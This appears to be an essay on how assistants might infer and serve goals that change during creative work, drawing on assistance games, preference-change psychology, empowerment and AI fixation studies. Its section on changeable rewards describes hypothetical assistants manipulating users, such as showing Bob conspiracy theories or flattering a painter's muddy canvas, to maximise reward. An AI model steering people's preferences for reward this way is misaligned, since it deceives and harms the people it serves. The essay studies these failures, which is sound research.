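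Generating plausible games is easier than working out which game someone is playing, though a companion paper gave a proof of concept for inferring game programs from behaviour. Many programs can fit a short record of play. A player who puts three balls in a bin might want the balls there, want to practise throwing, or want to clear the floor. The language used to write the programs also limits which goals can be inferred, since a language that cannot describe texture cannot express a goal about it.

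The players who invented these games formed new goals, as the children did when they followed the dots on the carpet. The program describes the goal once the player has it, but not how seeing a ball and a bin led to the idea.

### Assistance games with a changing set of goals

An assistant can ask about a goal that is hard to infer from actions alone. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an assistant who act in the same world and share one reward function. Only the person knows the preferences that determine the reward, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person does or says. It can weigh the burden of asking another question against the risk of doing the wrong thing. In the standard version, the person's preferences stay fixed and come from a set that the assistant knows in advance.

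Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a paper they revised in 2026, replace the single hidden preference with a set of goals that can change in number and content. They call this an open-universe assistance game. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies:

$$r(s, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[\,s \text{ satisfies } g\,]$$

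$G_t$ is the person's set of goals at time $t$, and the term in bold is 1 if the state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's example is a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Goals drop out of the set once the items in the basket satisfy them.

Exact inference is impossible in practice because a goal can be any description in ordinary language. GOOD, a method from Ma and colleagues, therefore approximates it with large language models. One model proposes lists of goals that fit the conversation, and another removes lists that no longer seem plausible. In one version, a language model then compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better represents what the person wants. Each list starts with one point for winning and one for losing, and each clear result adds two points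 to the relevant total. A list that wins its first three comparisons has 7 winning points out of 8, or 87.5 percent, which is enough for the assistant to act on it.

That percentage can rise without any new information from the person, because the language model can keep comparing lists using the same conversation. It is a useful measure of how consistently the model ranks a list above others, but it is not the probability that the person wants what is on the list.

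In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, ranking candidates by comparing pairs helped only when the list already contained a good one. When the researchers put the right answer among 20 candidates, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking a language model directly succeeded between 56 and 63 percent of the time. When the method had to generate its own candidates, comparing pairs was right only 33 percent of the time, about the same as the 37 percent for a language model given the question without any list.

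Ma and colleagues tested the full method on shopping, household tasks for a simulated robot, and programming. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The users in these tests were also language models. Each played a character from a written profile, such as Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes light lemon cakes. The researchers instructed the simulated users to follow their profiles and not to reveal their preferences too quickly.

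The profiles did not change during a conversation. Zoe's allergy and her taste for lemon were in the profile before the assistant's first question, so the assistant's list grew because she disclosed them slowly. These tests support the claim that keeping an explicit list of goals can help an assistant follow a long conversation. They do not show whether an assistant can follow someone whose goals change, even though the mathematical model allows for that.

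A few profiles gave less detail about what the shopper wanted. One described a shopper who chose food by tarot readings and mood, and it did not name any dishes. The simulated user may have had to invent details of the dinner during the conversation. But the researchers scored the result against the original profile, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the assistant noticed a new wish or just bought something that fit the general description.

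### A longer list, a switch and a new goal

Suppose an observer's best guess about what the person at the desk wants changes in the twentieth minute, from a tidy desk to a desk for drawing. Three histories could explain this change.

The person may have wanted a desk for drawing all along, and the observer may only now have thought of that goal. In that case the observer's list has grown, but the goal has stayed the same. The observer can represent this by proposing goals from partial results or by using a prior over programs. The earlier moves are still evidence about the goal, so the observer should reinterpret them.

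Or the person may have had both wishes for years and switched from one to the other, as a thirsty mouse switches from seeking water to going home. A switching model can represent this. The observer should use the first 20 minutes to learn about the wish for a tidy desk and the later moves to learn about the wish to draw. It should also allow for the person switching back.

If the person came to want a desk for drawing only because they took down the shelf, the activity created the goal. To represent this, a model needs a probability for the person's next set of goals, given what they want now, the state of the desk and what they have just done:

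$$P(G_{t+1} \mid G_t, s_t, a_t)$$

An open-universe assistance game includes this probability, but Ma and colleagues do not specify it, and GOOD does not estimate it. Ke and colleagues estimate how a mouse's location affects its next motive, but their model uses a fixed set of three motives.

To estimate how an activity creates goals, researchers would need records of many people who began with similar wishes and then saw different things happen. Neither the mouse recordings nor the conversations with simulated shoppers provide such records.

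## Telling an emerging goal from a fixed but unknown one

Researchers often can't tell just by watching the person at the desk whether that person discovered a taste for drawing they already had or formed a new goal. They can learn more by changing what happens to people and asking about their aims while they work.

### Two groups who lay the same tiles

Imagine two groups of people laying red and blue tiles one at a time. Everyone in the first group has a fixed taste, which is the probability that they pick red each time. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the group, and nobody knows their own. Nobody in the second group has a taste at first, but each tile a person lays makes them like its colour a little more. If they have laid $k$ red tiles out of $n$, the probability that the next one is red is

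$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose someone lays two red tiles and then a blue one. In the second group, the probability of this sequence is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$. In the first group, someone whose taste for red is $q$ lays this sequence with probability $q^2(1-q)$, and the average over all tastes is

$$\int_0^1 q^2(1-q)\,dq = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$$

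The two probabilities are equal for every possible sequence. Mathematicians call the second process Pólya's urn. An observer could watch a million people from each group and still not know which group was which. People in the second group even start to look as if they have fixed tastes, because each person's share of red tiles stabilizes over time.

The people laying the tiles could not tell either. Someone in the first group who infers their existing taste from the tiles they have laid should estimate it at $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which at every step equals the other person's newly formed inclination.

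Other ways of forming a taste would not match a fixed taste so exactly, but an observer who does not know how a person's tastes form cannot count on finding a difference. The groups will behave differently, though, if an experimenter chooses their first tiles. Suppose everyone has to begin with two red tiles. If laying a tile on instruction has the same effect as choosing it, people in the second group will then pick red with probability 3/4. People in the first group will still pick it half the time on average, because the experimenter's tiles have nothing to do with their tastes.

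### The dispute over Picasso's sketches

Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about *Guernica*, Pablo Picasso's 1937 painting about the bombing of a Basque town, for which he made dozens of dated sketches. Dean Keith Simonton argued that the sketches wander, with false starts and some later versions that resemble the finished painting less than earlier ones do. Robert Weisberg argued that Picasso was working out an early idea, since sketches from the first day already include the bull, the horse and the woman holding a light.

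Both could be partly right, because Picasso may have settled the overall arrangement early and kept changing the figures. But neither pattern shows whether the goal was fixed. An artist can try many different things while looking for a picture that suits a lasting taste, or work steadily towards an idea that came to them that morning.

The date of the bombing is more helpful. Picasso already had a commission for a large painting, and in mid-April he was sketching an artist's studio for it. The bombing took place on 26 April, and he began the *Guernica* sketches on 1 May. By then he cannot have had the goal of responding to the attack for more than a few days, though his interest in bulls and horses was much older.

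### Other reasons for a change in behaviour

Suppose someone lays both colours evenly for a while and then uses mostly red. They may have formed a goal, but they may also have been learning their own taste, like the film viewer who discovers they like thrillers.

People whose choices change as they work could also be learning what the materials can do. A potter who switches to a red glaze because the blue one keeps cracking still wants the same kind of pot. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by teaching participants about the materials beforehand and testing what they know.

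Habit and exposure are harder to separate from a goal. People tend to grow fonder of things they see often (the mere exposure effect), and they may treat their own past behaviour as evidence of what they like. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, assumes there was a good reason and buys it again, having forgotten that they were in a rush the first time. The shopper may have a new liking for the shampoo without having a new goal. Giving people new materials can help tell these cases apart. Someone who reaches for the left-hand box out of habit may do so whatever is in it, while someone who wants their design to look like a sunset will look for red and orange.

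Finally, the change may be due to chance. Someone who picks each colour half the time will lay at least nine of ten tiles in the same colour about 2 percent of the time. In a group of 200 people, about four would do this without preferring either colour.

### Varying the accident

Researchers can test whether an early accident gave people a goal by assigning the accident at random. Each participant could start with five red and five blue tiles on the table. For half of them, the red tiles would touch and the blue ones would be scattered, and for the other half it would be the other way round. Since everyone would see the same number of tiles in each colour, differences in initial exposure could not explain the results. Participants would then make several designs in each colour, followed by one however they liked.

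If people are discovering fixed tastes, the cluster may influence them at first, but the two groups should end up using about the same amount of red on average. If the cluster gave people a goal, the groups should keep using different amounts. This would be path dependence, in which the end result depends on the order of events even after long experience. Ariely and colleagues found a lasting effect from a similar accident, the arbitrary first prices they gave people. Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, that effect should fade with practice.

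The main weakness of this design is that people who explore too little can keep making different choices even if they have the same fixed taste. Suppose everyone would enjoy making blue designs at 7 out of 10 and red designs at 6, but expects only 5 from a colour they have not tried. People who start with red get 6 from it and never try blue, while people who start with blue get 7 and never try red. The lasting difference looks like an emerging goal, but the people who started with red would prefer blue if they tried it.

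Real people sometimes stop exploring too soon. In four studies reported in *Path dependent preferences* (Hoeffler, Ariely and West, 2006), people whose first experiences were good searched less, tried a narrower range of options and developed their preferences less. Everyone in the tile experiment should therefore have to make several designs in both colours.

Even equal experience may not be enough. *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* (DeKay, 2015) describes how people who tentatively favour one option tend to judge later information in its favour. Someone who began with a red cluster might make six blue designs and be too critical of all of them. They could have the same taste as everyone else but be slower to discover it.

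Convergence can also be misleading, because people who spend hours with the same tiles may arrive at the same new goal, as the nine litter-bin designers did with newspapers. So if both groups have had plenty of experience with each colour, a lasting difference between them is stronger evidence for an emerging goal than convergence is for a fixed one.

People who always liked large patches of any one colour might also continue with whichever colour happened to form a cluster. As with the architect's courtyard, the researcher could propose a substitute, such as replacing every red tile in a finished design with a blue one.

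### Randomising early choices

The closest existing experiment used bets. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether merely choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again. They had to control people's early choices and wanted to do so without deceiving anyone.

They first showed people a target bet next to another bet, which was chosen at random to be plainly better or plainly worse. For example, one target gave a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. The other bet might be identical except that the chance of £4.70 was five percentage points higher or lower. Anyone who wanted more money would reject the target when the other bet was better and choose it when the other bet was worse. Everyone then chose between the target and a new bet that involved a real trade-off, such as a 38 percent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. There were eight targets, and one of each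 person's choices counted for real money.

The analysis covered 586 people who never picked a plainly worse bet. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them over the new bets 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. In four of the eight pairs, the target was so attractive that nearly everyone chose it, which left little room for an effect. In the four harder pairs, the two groups still differed very little, choosing the target 60 and 58 percent of the time. Both groups had seen the targets before, so mere exposure should have affected them equally.

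These results suggest that an arbitrary early choice has little effect on later choices between clearly described bets. They are less informative about creative work. Sessions averaged under seven minutes, and taking the better of two bets is unlikely to give anyone a new idea, whereas someone who notices a cluster of red tiles might see the start of a design.

### How much a belief should move

Researchers could also study how people's beliefs about their own taste change as they work. Someone who is rationally learning a fixed fact should on average become more certain as their beliefs change. If they keep switching between opposite views without becoming more certain, they are probably not rationally learning a fixed fact.

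Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a paper they published in final form in 2021, turned this idea into a test. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a person gives to a statement at time $t$, from the start at time 0 to the end at time $T$. The movement of their beliefs is the sum of the squared changes:

$$M = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

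Their uncertainty at any time is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is greatest, at 0.25, when $p_t$ is 0.5 and falls to zero when they are certain. For someone who starts with an accurate prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

To see why, consider a single step from a belief $p$ to a belief $q$. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

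$$(q-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\right] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

A Bayesian cannot expect their belief to move in a particular direction. If they expect to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. The average value of $q$ is therefore $p$, so the average of the right-hand side is zero.

For example, suppose someone is waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both be heads. Their belief that both will be heads starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals their initial uncertainty, $0.25 \times 0.75$, which falls to 0 by the end.

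Now suppose someone's probability that they prefer red goes from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.2 and back to 0.9. The movement is $0.16 + 0.49 + 0.49 = 1.14$. Their uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, so the movement is about seven times the reduction in uncertainty.

One path like this proves little, because a rational person can receive misleading evidence by chance. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, movement exceeds 2.69 no more than 5 percent of the time, and 1.14 is well below that. Unless movement is that extreme, only averages over many paths are informative. They recommend using the standard statistical test only when total movement across all the paths is at least 3.

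Augenblick and Rabin developed the test for beliefs about events such as elections, and did not propose applying it to goals. A researcher could do so by asking people every few minutes how likely they are to prefer red once they have tried both colours properly. Excess movement in their answers, averaged over many people, would be evidence that they were not rationally learning a fixed taste. One explanation would be that their tastes were changing and they kept mistaking their latest inclination for a permanent one.

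Excess movement also has more ordinary causes. Random variation in people's answers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds about 0.02 to the expected excess at each step. Over 20 steps that is 0.4, more than the largest possible reduction in uncertainty. People may also overreact to what they learn. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A single tile is probably weak evidence about someone's taste, so their beliefs may swing too much even if the taste is fixed.

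Some excess movement is therefore normal. Augenblick and Rabin analysed the predictions of more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20 percent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others, so a study of goals should compare each person with themselves. Participants could report on their taste and also estimate the proportion of red tiles in a closed bag as they draw from it. The study would then measure how much more excess movement there is in their beliefs about their taste than in their beliefs about the tiles.

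The test also misses a common change. When $p$ is 0.5, the term $2p-1$ is zero, so a first step away from 0.5 never adds to the excess. Suppose someone starts undecided at 0.5, jumps to 0.9 when they see a red cluster and stays there. The movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.16, whether they discovered an existing taste or formed a new one.

Passing the test is not evidence of a fixed goal, because a person can also pass it while their goals are forming. Someone who knows that they tend to develop tastes as they work could rationally forecast which colour they will end up preferring. The movement in their forecasts would then equal the reduction in their uncertainty on average, even though the taste did not exist at the start.

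### Asking people what they want

Researchers could ask people what they are trying to make, once before they start, at intervals while they work, and again when they finish. If someone describes a design before seeing the tiles and then makes it, they probably had the goal from the beginning. If they can't describe one, that is weaker evidence that they had no goal.

Answers given afterwards are the least reliable, since people will readily explain choices they did not make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some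 mentioned details that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

People can explain a choice without remembering how they made it, so an artist looking at a finished drawing might sincerely but mistakenly say that they had wanted the prism in it from the start.

A mistaken belief about a past choice can also change what someone wants. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces again and then rate each face separately. People became more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen, and rated them as more attractive. Their later answers could therefore describe their current preference accurately without matching their original one.

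Since talking about the work can change it, researchers could question a random half of the participants and compare the finished designs.

### How fixed preferences can seem to change

Measuring people's preferences before and after a choice might seem safer than relying on their memory. Psychologists did this for more than fifty years with the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Psychologists call this spreading, and many took it as evidence that making a choice changes what people like.

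Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people can show the same pattern even if their preferences never change. Suppose someone's true liking for two posters is 6 and 8, but they are distracted and rate both 7. They will probably choose the poster they like more. If they rate the posters more accurately the second time, the chosen one will rise to 8 and the rejected one will fall to 6. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed, even though it looks as if choosing changed the person's taste.

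A similar problem affected an experiment with four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child first chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 percent if the first choice had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting a sticker made children like it less.

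Chen and Risen explain the mistake with fruit. Suppose a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry the same but slightly prefers some to others. There are six possible orders of preference. If the child chooses the apple over the banana, three remain likely: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The banana is ahead of the cherry in only one of them, so a child whose tastes never change should pick the banana over the cherry about a third of the time, which is close to the result of 37 percent.

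To test their argument with adults, Chen and Risen asked people to rank 15 art prints twice, and to choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it, when the choice could not have caused any change between the rankings. The table shows the average spreading, which is the number of places the chosen print moved up plus the number the rejected one moved down.

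| Experiment | People who chose before the second ranking | People who chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people, who would receive one of several chosen prints | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

People showed spreading even when they had not yet chosen. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. It was larger in the second experiment but narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). Choosing may therefore have added to the spreading in the second experiment, but about half of it would have happened anyway.

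Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that the standard method produces positive spreading whenever people have fixed preferences, rate items imperfectly and tend to choose what they like. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is not true in general, with a model that meets the assumptions but can produce negative spreading. The result does hold when the two items have the same initial rating, as the posters did. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still think the method is flawed, because it can produce an apparent change in preferences when there has been none.

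Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this by simulating people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated people showed spreading after difficult choices but almost none after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign that people were justifying difficult decisions to themselves.

Researchers have since corrected for the problem. Some compare people who choose before the second rating with people who choose after it. Others make sure the choice does not depend on what people like. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen,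 but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore probably changes preferences, but by less than the original method suggested. The effect may be stronger for things like pictures and holidays, which people can see in more than one way, than for bets whose odds and prizes are shown on the screen.

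Studies of creative work could easily repeat the mistake of treating a revealed preference as a new one. Suppose a researcher asks art students to rate different textures before and after they choose objects for a still life and draw it, and finds that those who drew a metal gearshift rate metal higher afterwards. The drawing may have changed their taste, or it may have revealed a liking for metal that their first ratings missed. To find out how much of the change drawing caused, the researcher could have other students give both sets of ratings before they draw anything, then group them by what they go on to draw, as with the first students.

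### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would have to measure both the tastes people bring to their work and the effect of what happens during it. A few weeks before the session, researchers could estimate each person's tastes from their ratings of designs in other materials. At the start of the session, they would teach everyone what the tiles can do and randomly assign each person an early red or blue cluster. They would record what people saw and made, and ask a random half about their aims along the way. Everyone would then make several designs in each colour before making one of their own.

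The most important test would be whether the early cluster helped predict the final design after accounting for people's earlier ratings. If the ratings predicted the design well and the cluster didn't improve the prediction, a fixed taste would be the better explanation. If people with the same ratings made different designs depending on which cluster they saw, the accident would probably have helped create the goal. Taste and accident could both matter, since people who already liked strong contrasts might be more likely to turn a cluster into a design.

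The researchers should repeat the test at least a week later, because most preference changes in the job-choice experiments had faded by then. Simon and colleagues suggest that changes may last longer when someone faces a new situation or keeps returning to a decision. Both are common in creative work, so a new goal might outlast the changes they measured.

The later session should use different materials, such as paint or fabric, so that the researchers can tell a goal from a habit of picking up certain tiles. They could also offer to swap the colours in the finished design, to find out whether people wanted red or only a large patch of one colour.

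Such a study would need many participants. Alós-Ferrer and Granic calculated that they needed 650 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would take roughly 160 people, which at three hours each is still about 480 hours of participants' time.

The results would show how often an accident changes people's goals, but not whether it did so for a particular person. Nobody can see how the person at the desk would have felt that same morning if the shelf had stayed up. At best, an assistant could estimate the probability that taking down the shelf gave them the idea of drawing there.

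## Which goal an assistant should serve while the work is under way

Suppose someone starts painting a harbour full of boats. Halfway through, a grey wash spreads over the boats. The painter likes the effect and begins to want a picture of fog. An assistant that mixes paint and suggests next steps could infer both goals perfectly and still not know which to serve. Its help can also change the painter's final goal. If it shows the painter some sunsets, they may decide to paint one.

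### Rewards that an assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of them, written $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything in the person's state of mind that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world:

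$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the assistant's action $a_t$. Carroll and colleagues assume that the model already specifies every state of mind the person could reach and how each action affects those states. It therefore includes even goals that the painter has not yet formed.

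In the main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob believe them, and doing nothing makes him stop believing them. The table shows how Bob evaluates each action in each state of mind.

| Bob's state of mind | Assistant shows him theories | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant maximises the total reward as Bob feels it at each step. Doing nothing gives a reward of 10 per step. Showing him theories gives a reward of −100 at the first step, while he is still his original self, and 100 at each later step. Over two steps, doing nothing gives the higher total, 20 against 0. Over three steps, showing him theories gives the higher total, 100 against 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each extra step.

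The original Bob would want the assistant never to show him theories, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, so knowing both reward functions exactly is not enough for the assistant to decide what to do.

Painting fog may be slow and frustrating, while painting a sunset may be easy and pleasant. An assistant that maximised the painter's satisfaction at each moment would have a reason to steer them towards the sunset, if enough of the session remained to make up for any initial annoyance.

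### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have.

| Objective | How it scores the assistant's actions |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | By what the person wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | By what the person would have wanted at each step without the assistant |
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each step |
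| Constrained real-time reward | As above, but the assistant must not alter how the person's wants develop |
| Myopic reward | By what the person wants now, counting only the next step |
| Final reward | By what the person wants at the end |
| Privileged reward | By one evaluation that someone has picked as the correct one |
| ParetoUD | By every evaluation the person could come to have |

An assistant that served the painter's initial goal would keep mixing colours for the boats and suggesting ways to stop the fog from hiding them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving the initial goal can also change what someone wants. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry after he had come to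 dislike it.

Under the natural shifts objective, the assistant would support the fog if the painter would have arrived at it alone. The assistant would have to guess whether that is true, because nobody can watch the same painting develop without its involvement. The objective would also give no weight to a goal that only the assistant's suggestion could have prompted, however much the painter came to care about it.

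Using the painter's current evaluation avoids that problem, but the real-time version favours the easy sunset. The constrained version would let the assistant wash brushes and pass colours, but forbid any suggestion that might give the painter a new idea. In most of the paper's examples, it allows the assistant only to do nothing. A myopic assistant would help with the fog because the painter wants fog now. It has no reason to change the painter's taste for the sake of later rewards, but it might add a bright highlight that pleases the painter for a minute and muddies the wet paint underneath. Carroll and colleagues compare this to clickbait, which attracts readers at first but then loses their trust.

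Artists often know what they were after only once they have finished, which is a reason to judge an assistant by their final evaluation. But an assistant judged this way can succeed by changing how the artist judges the work. Convincing a painter that a muddy canvas is a masterpiece would score as well as helping them improve it. In Bob's case, this objective rewards influence even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots, on ratings people give after reading the answers.

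An assistant could give priority to one evaluation, such as the painter's when rested and well informed. This works if someone picks the right evaluation, but how to pick it is the original problem.

Under ParetoUD, the assistant may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. Clean water and better light would pass, because they would suit the person whether they were painting boats, fog or a sunset. Painting over the boats would not, because the version who wanted a harbour would object. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

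The second condition of this test rules out doing nothing whenever another policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) overlooks this when it objects that doing nothing always passes, so an assistant would often recommend it. The concern is still reasonable for creative work, where helping with one picture often means covering up another.

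### Why adding the reward to the state is not enough

One could try to avoid the choice by treating the painter's current goal as one more fact about the state, like how wet the paint is. A single, unchanging reward function could then depend on it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the reward for each step would have the form

$$r_t = R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

The painter may want fog just before the assistant shows a sunset ($\theta_t$) and a sunset just after ($\theta_{t+1}$). The formula can include both evaluations but does not determine how to combine them. Using only the earlier one gives the real-time objective, which favours turning Bob into a believer. The designer would also have to defend any other rule.

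Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any of these objectives, provided its state includes the whole history. The same flexibility lets a history-dependent reward fit any behaviour. Since every objective can be expressed this way, the formalism gives no reason to choose one over another.

Comparing the rewards does not settle the question either. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge but, once energised, is glad of it and wants more. Her rewards are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, so their reasons must depend on facts the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are false or whether Diana asked for a trainer.

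### Keeping options open

An assistant could instead try to increase what the person is able to do, without deciding what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this on empowerment, which measures how much control someone has over what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

$A$ is a sequence of actions the person could take from state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state they would end up in. $I$ is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reveals about the end state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the person can reach, so someone who can reach eight has 3 bits of empowerment.

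In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. Each kind of assistant had 100 trials.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
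| Increase the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person waited beside it and gave no further clues. This is encouraging for emerging goals, since a list of candidate goals drawn up early may well omit one that the person forms later. But the help was slower, and each simulated person had a fixed goal from the start.

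Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that could not see the landing site. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, and 17 percent without it. But if the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented them from landing. An assistant trained only to keep a painter's options open would similarly hinder the painter, because a blank canvas allows more pictures than a half-finished one.

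*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that completes code. The assistant was trained to write only what a language model finds predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Each training example ends just before the combined probability of its text falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16 (about 0.06) and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first three have a combined probability of 0.36, but adding the fourth would reduce it to 0.036, so the example ends after the third.

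Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one that could add up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, and 78 percent said they preferred the one that stopped at decisions. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333 for the ordinary one), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 percent, compared with 6.2 percent). But the participants were solving set programming problems with tests for the right answer. In a story or a painting, the predictable continuation is often the conventional one, so an assistant that fills it in could still make a decision for the person without detecting it.

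Protecting one person's options can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to 400 randomly generated grids. An assistant that increased the user's empowerment left the bystander with less control in 27 to 56 percent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's control in 49 to 96 percent, so the result is not a good reason to return to inferring goals. The 96 percent came from a version that could freeze the bystander in place. When the assistant weighted both people's empowerment equally, the bystander often benefited, but the user earned less reward.

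### Whether AI suggestions narrow creative work

An assistant could also show the painter several different directions. This risks design fixation, in which people unknowingly stay close to examples they have seen.

*Timing Matters* (2025) tested whether it helps people to think for themselves before using a language model. Thirty participants used a model from the start to come up with ideas for writing, and another 30 used it only after producing ideas of their own. The average similarity between a participant's ideas and the model's was 0.90 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The second group also wrote more supporting ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). The diversity of ideas did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not establish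 that early suggestions reduce the range of people's ideas.

Other experiments conflict on whether AI narrows the range of ideas people explore. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people using the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people using Google Image Search or no aid. The Midjourney users often copied elements of the generated images. By contrast, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues in which generative AI improved creative performance in design work, apparently by reducing fixation. It adds that these studies do not show whether AI can open some directions and close others for the same person in the same session.

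Making a group's work more alike is also different from narrowing one person's choices. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI ideas made stories more creative on average but also more similar to each other. A writer could have considered more plots than usual and still chosen the same one as many others.

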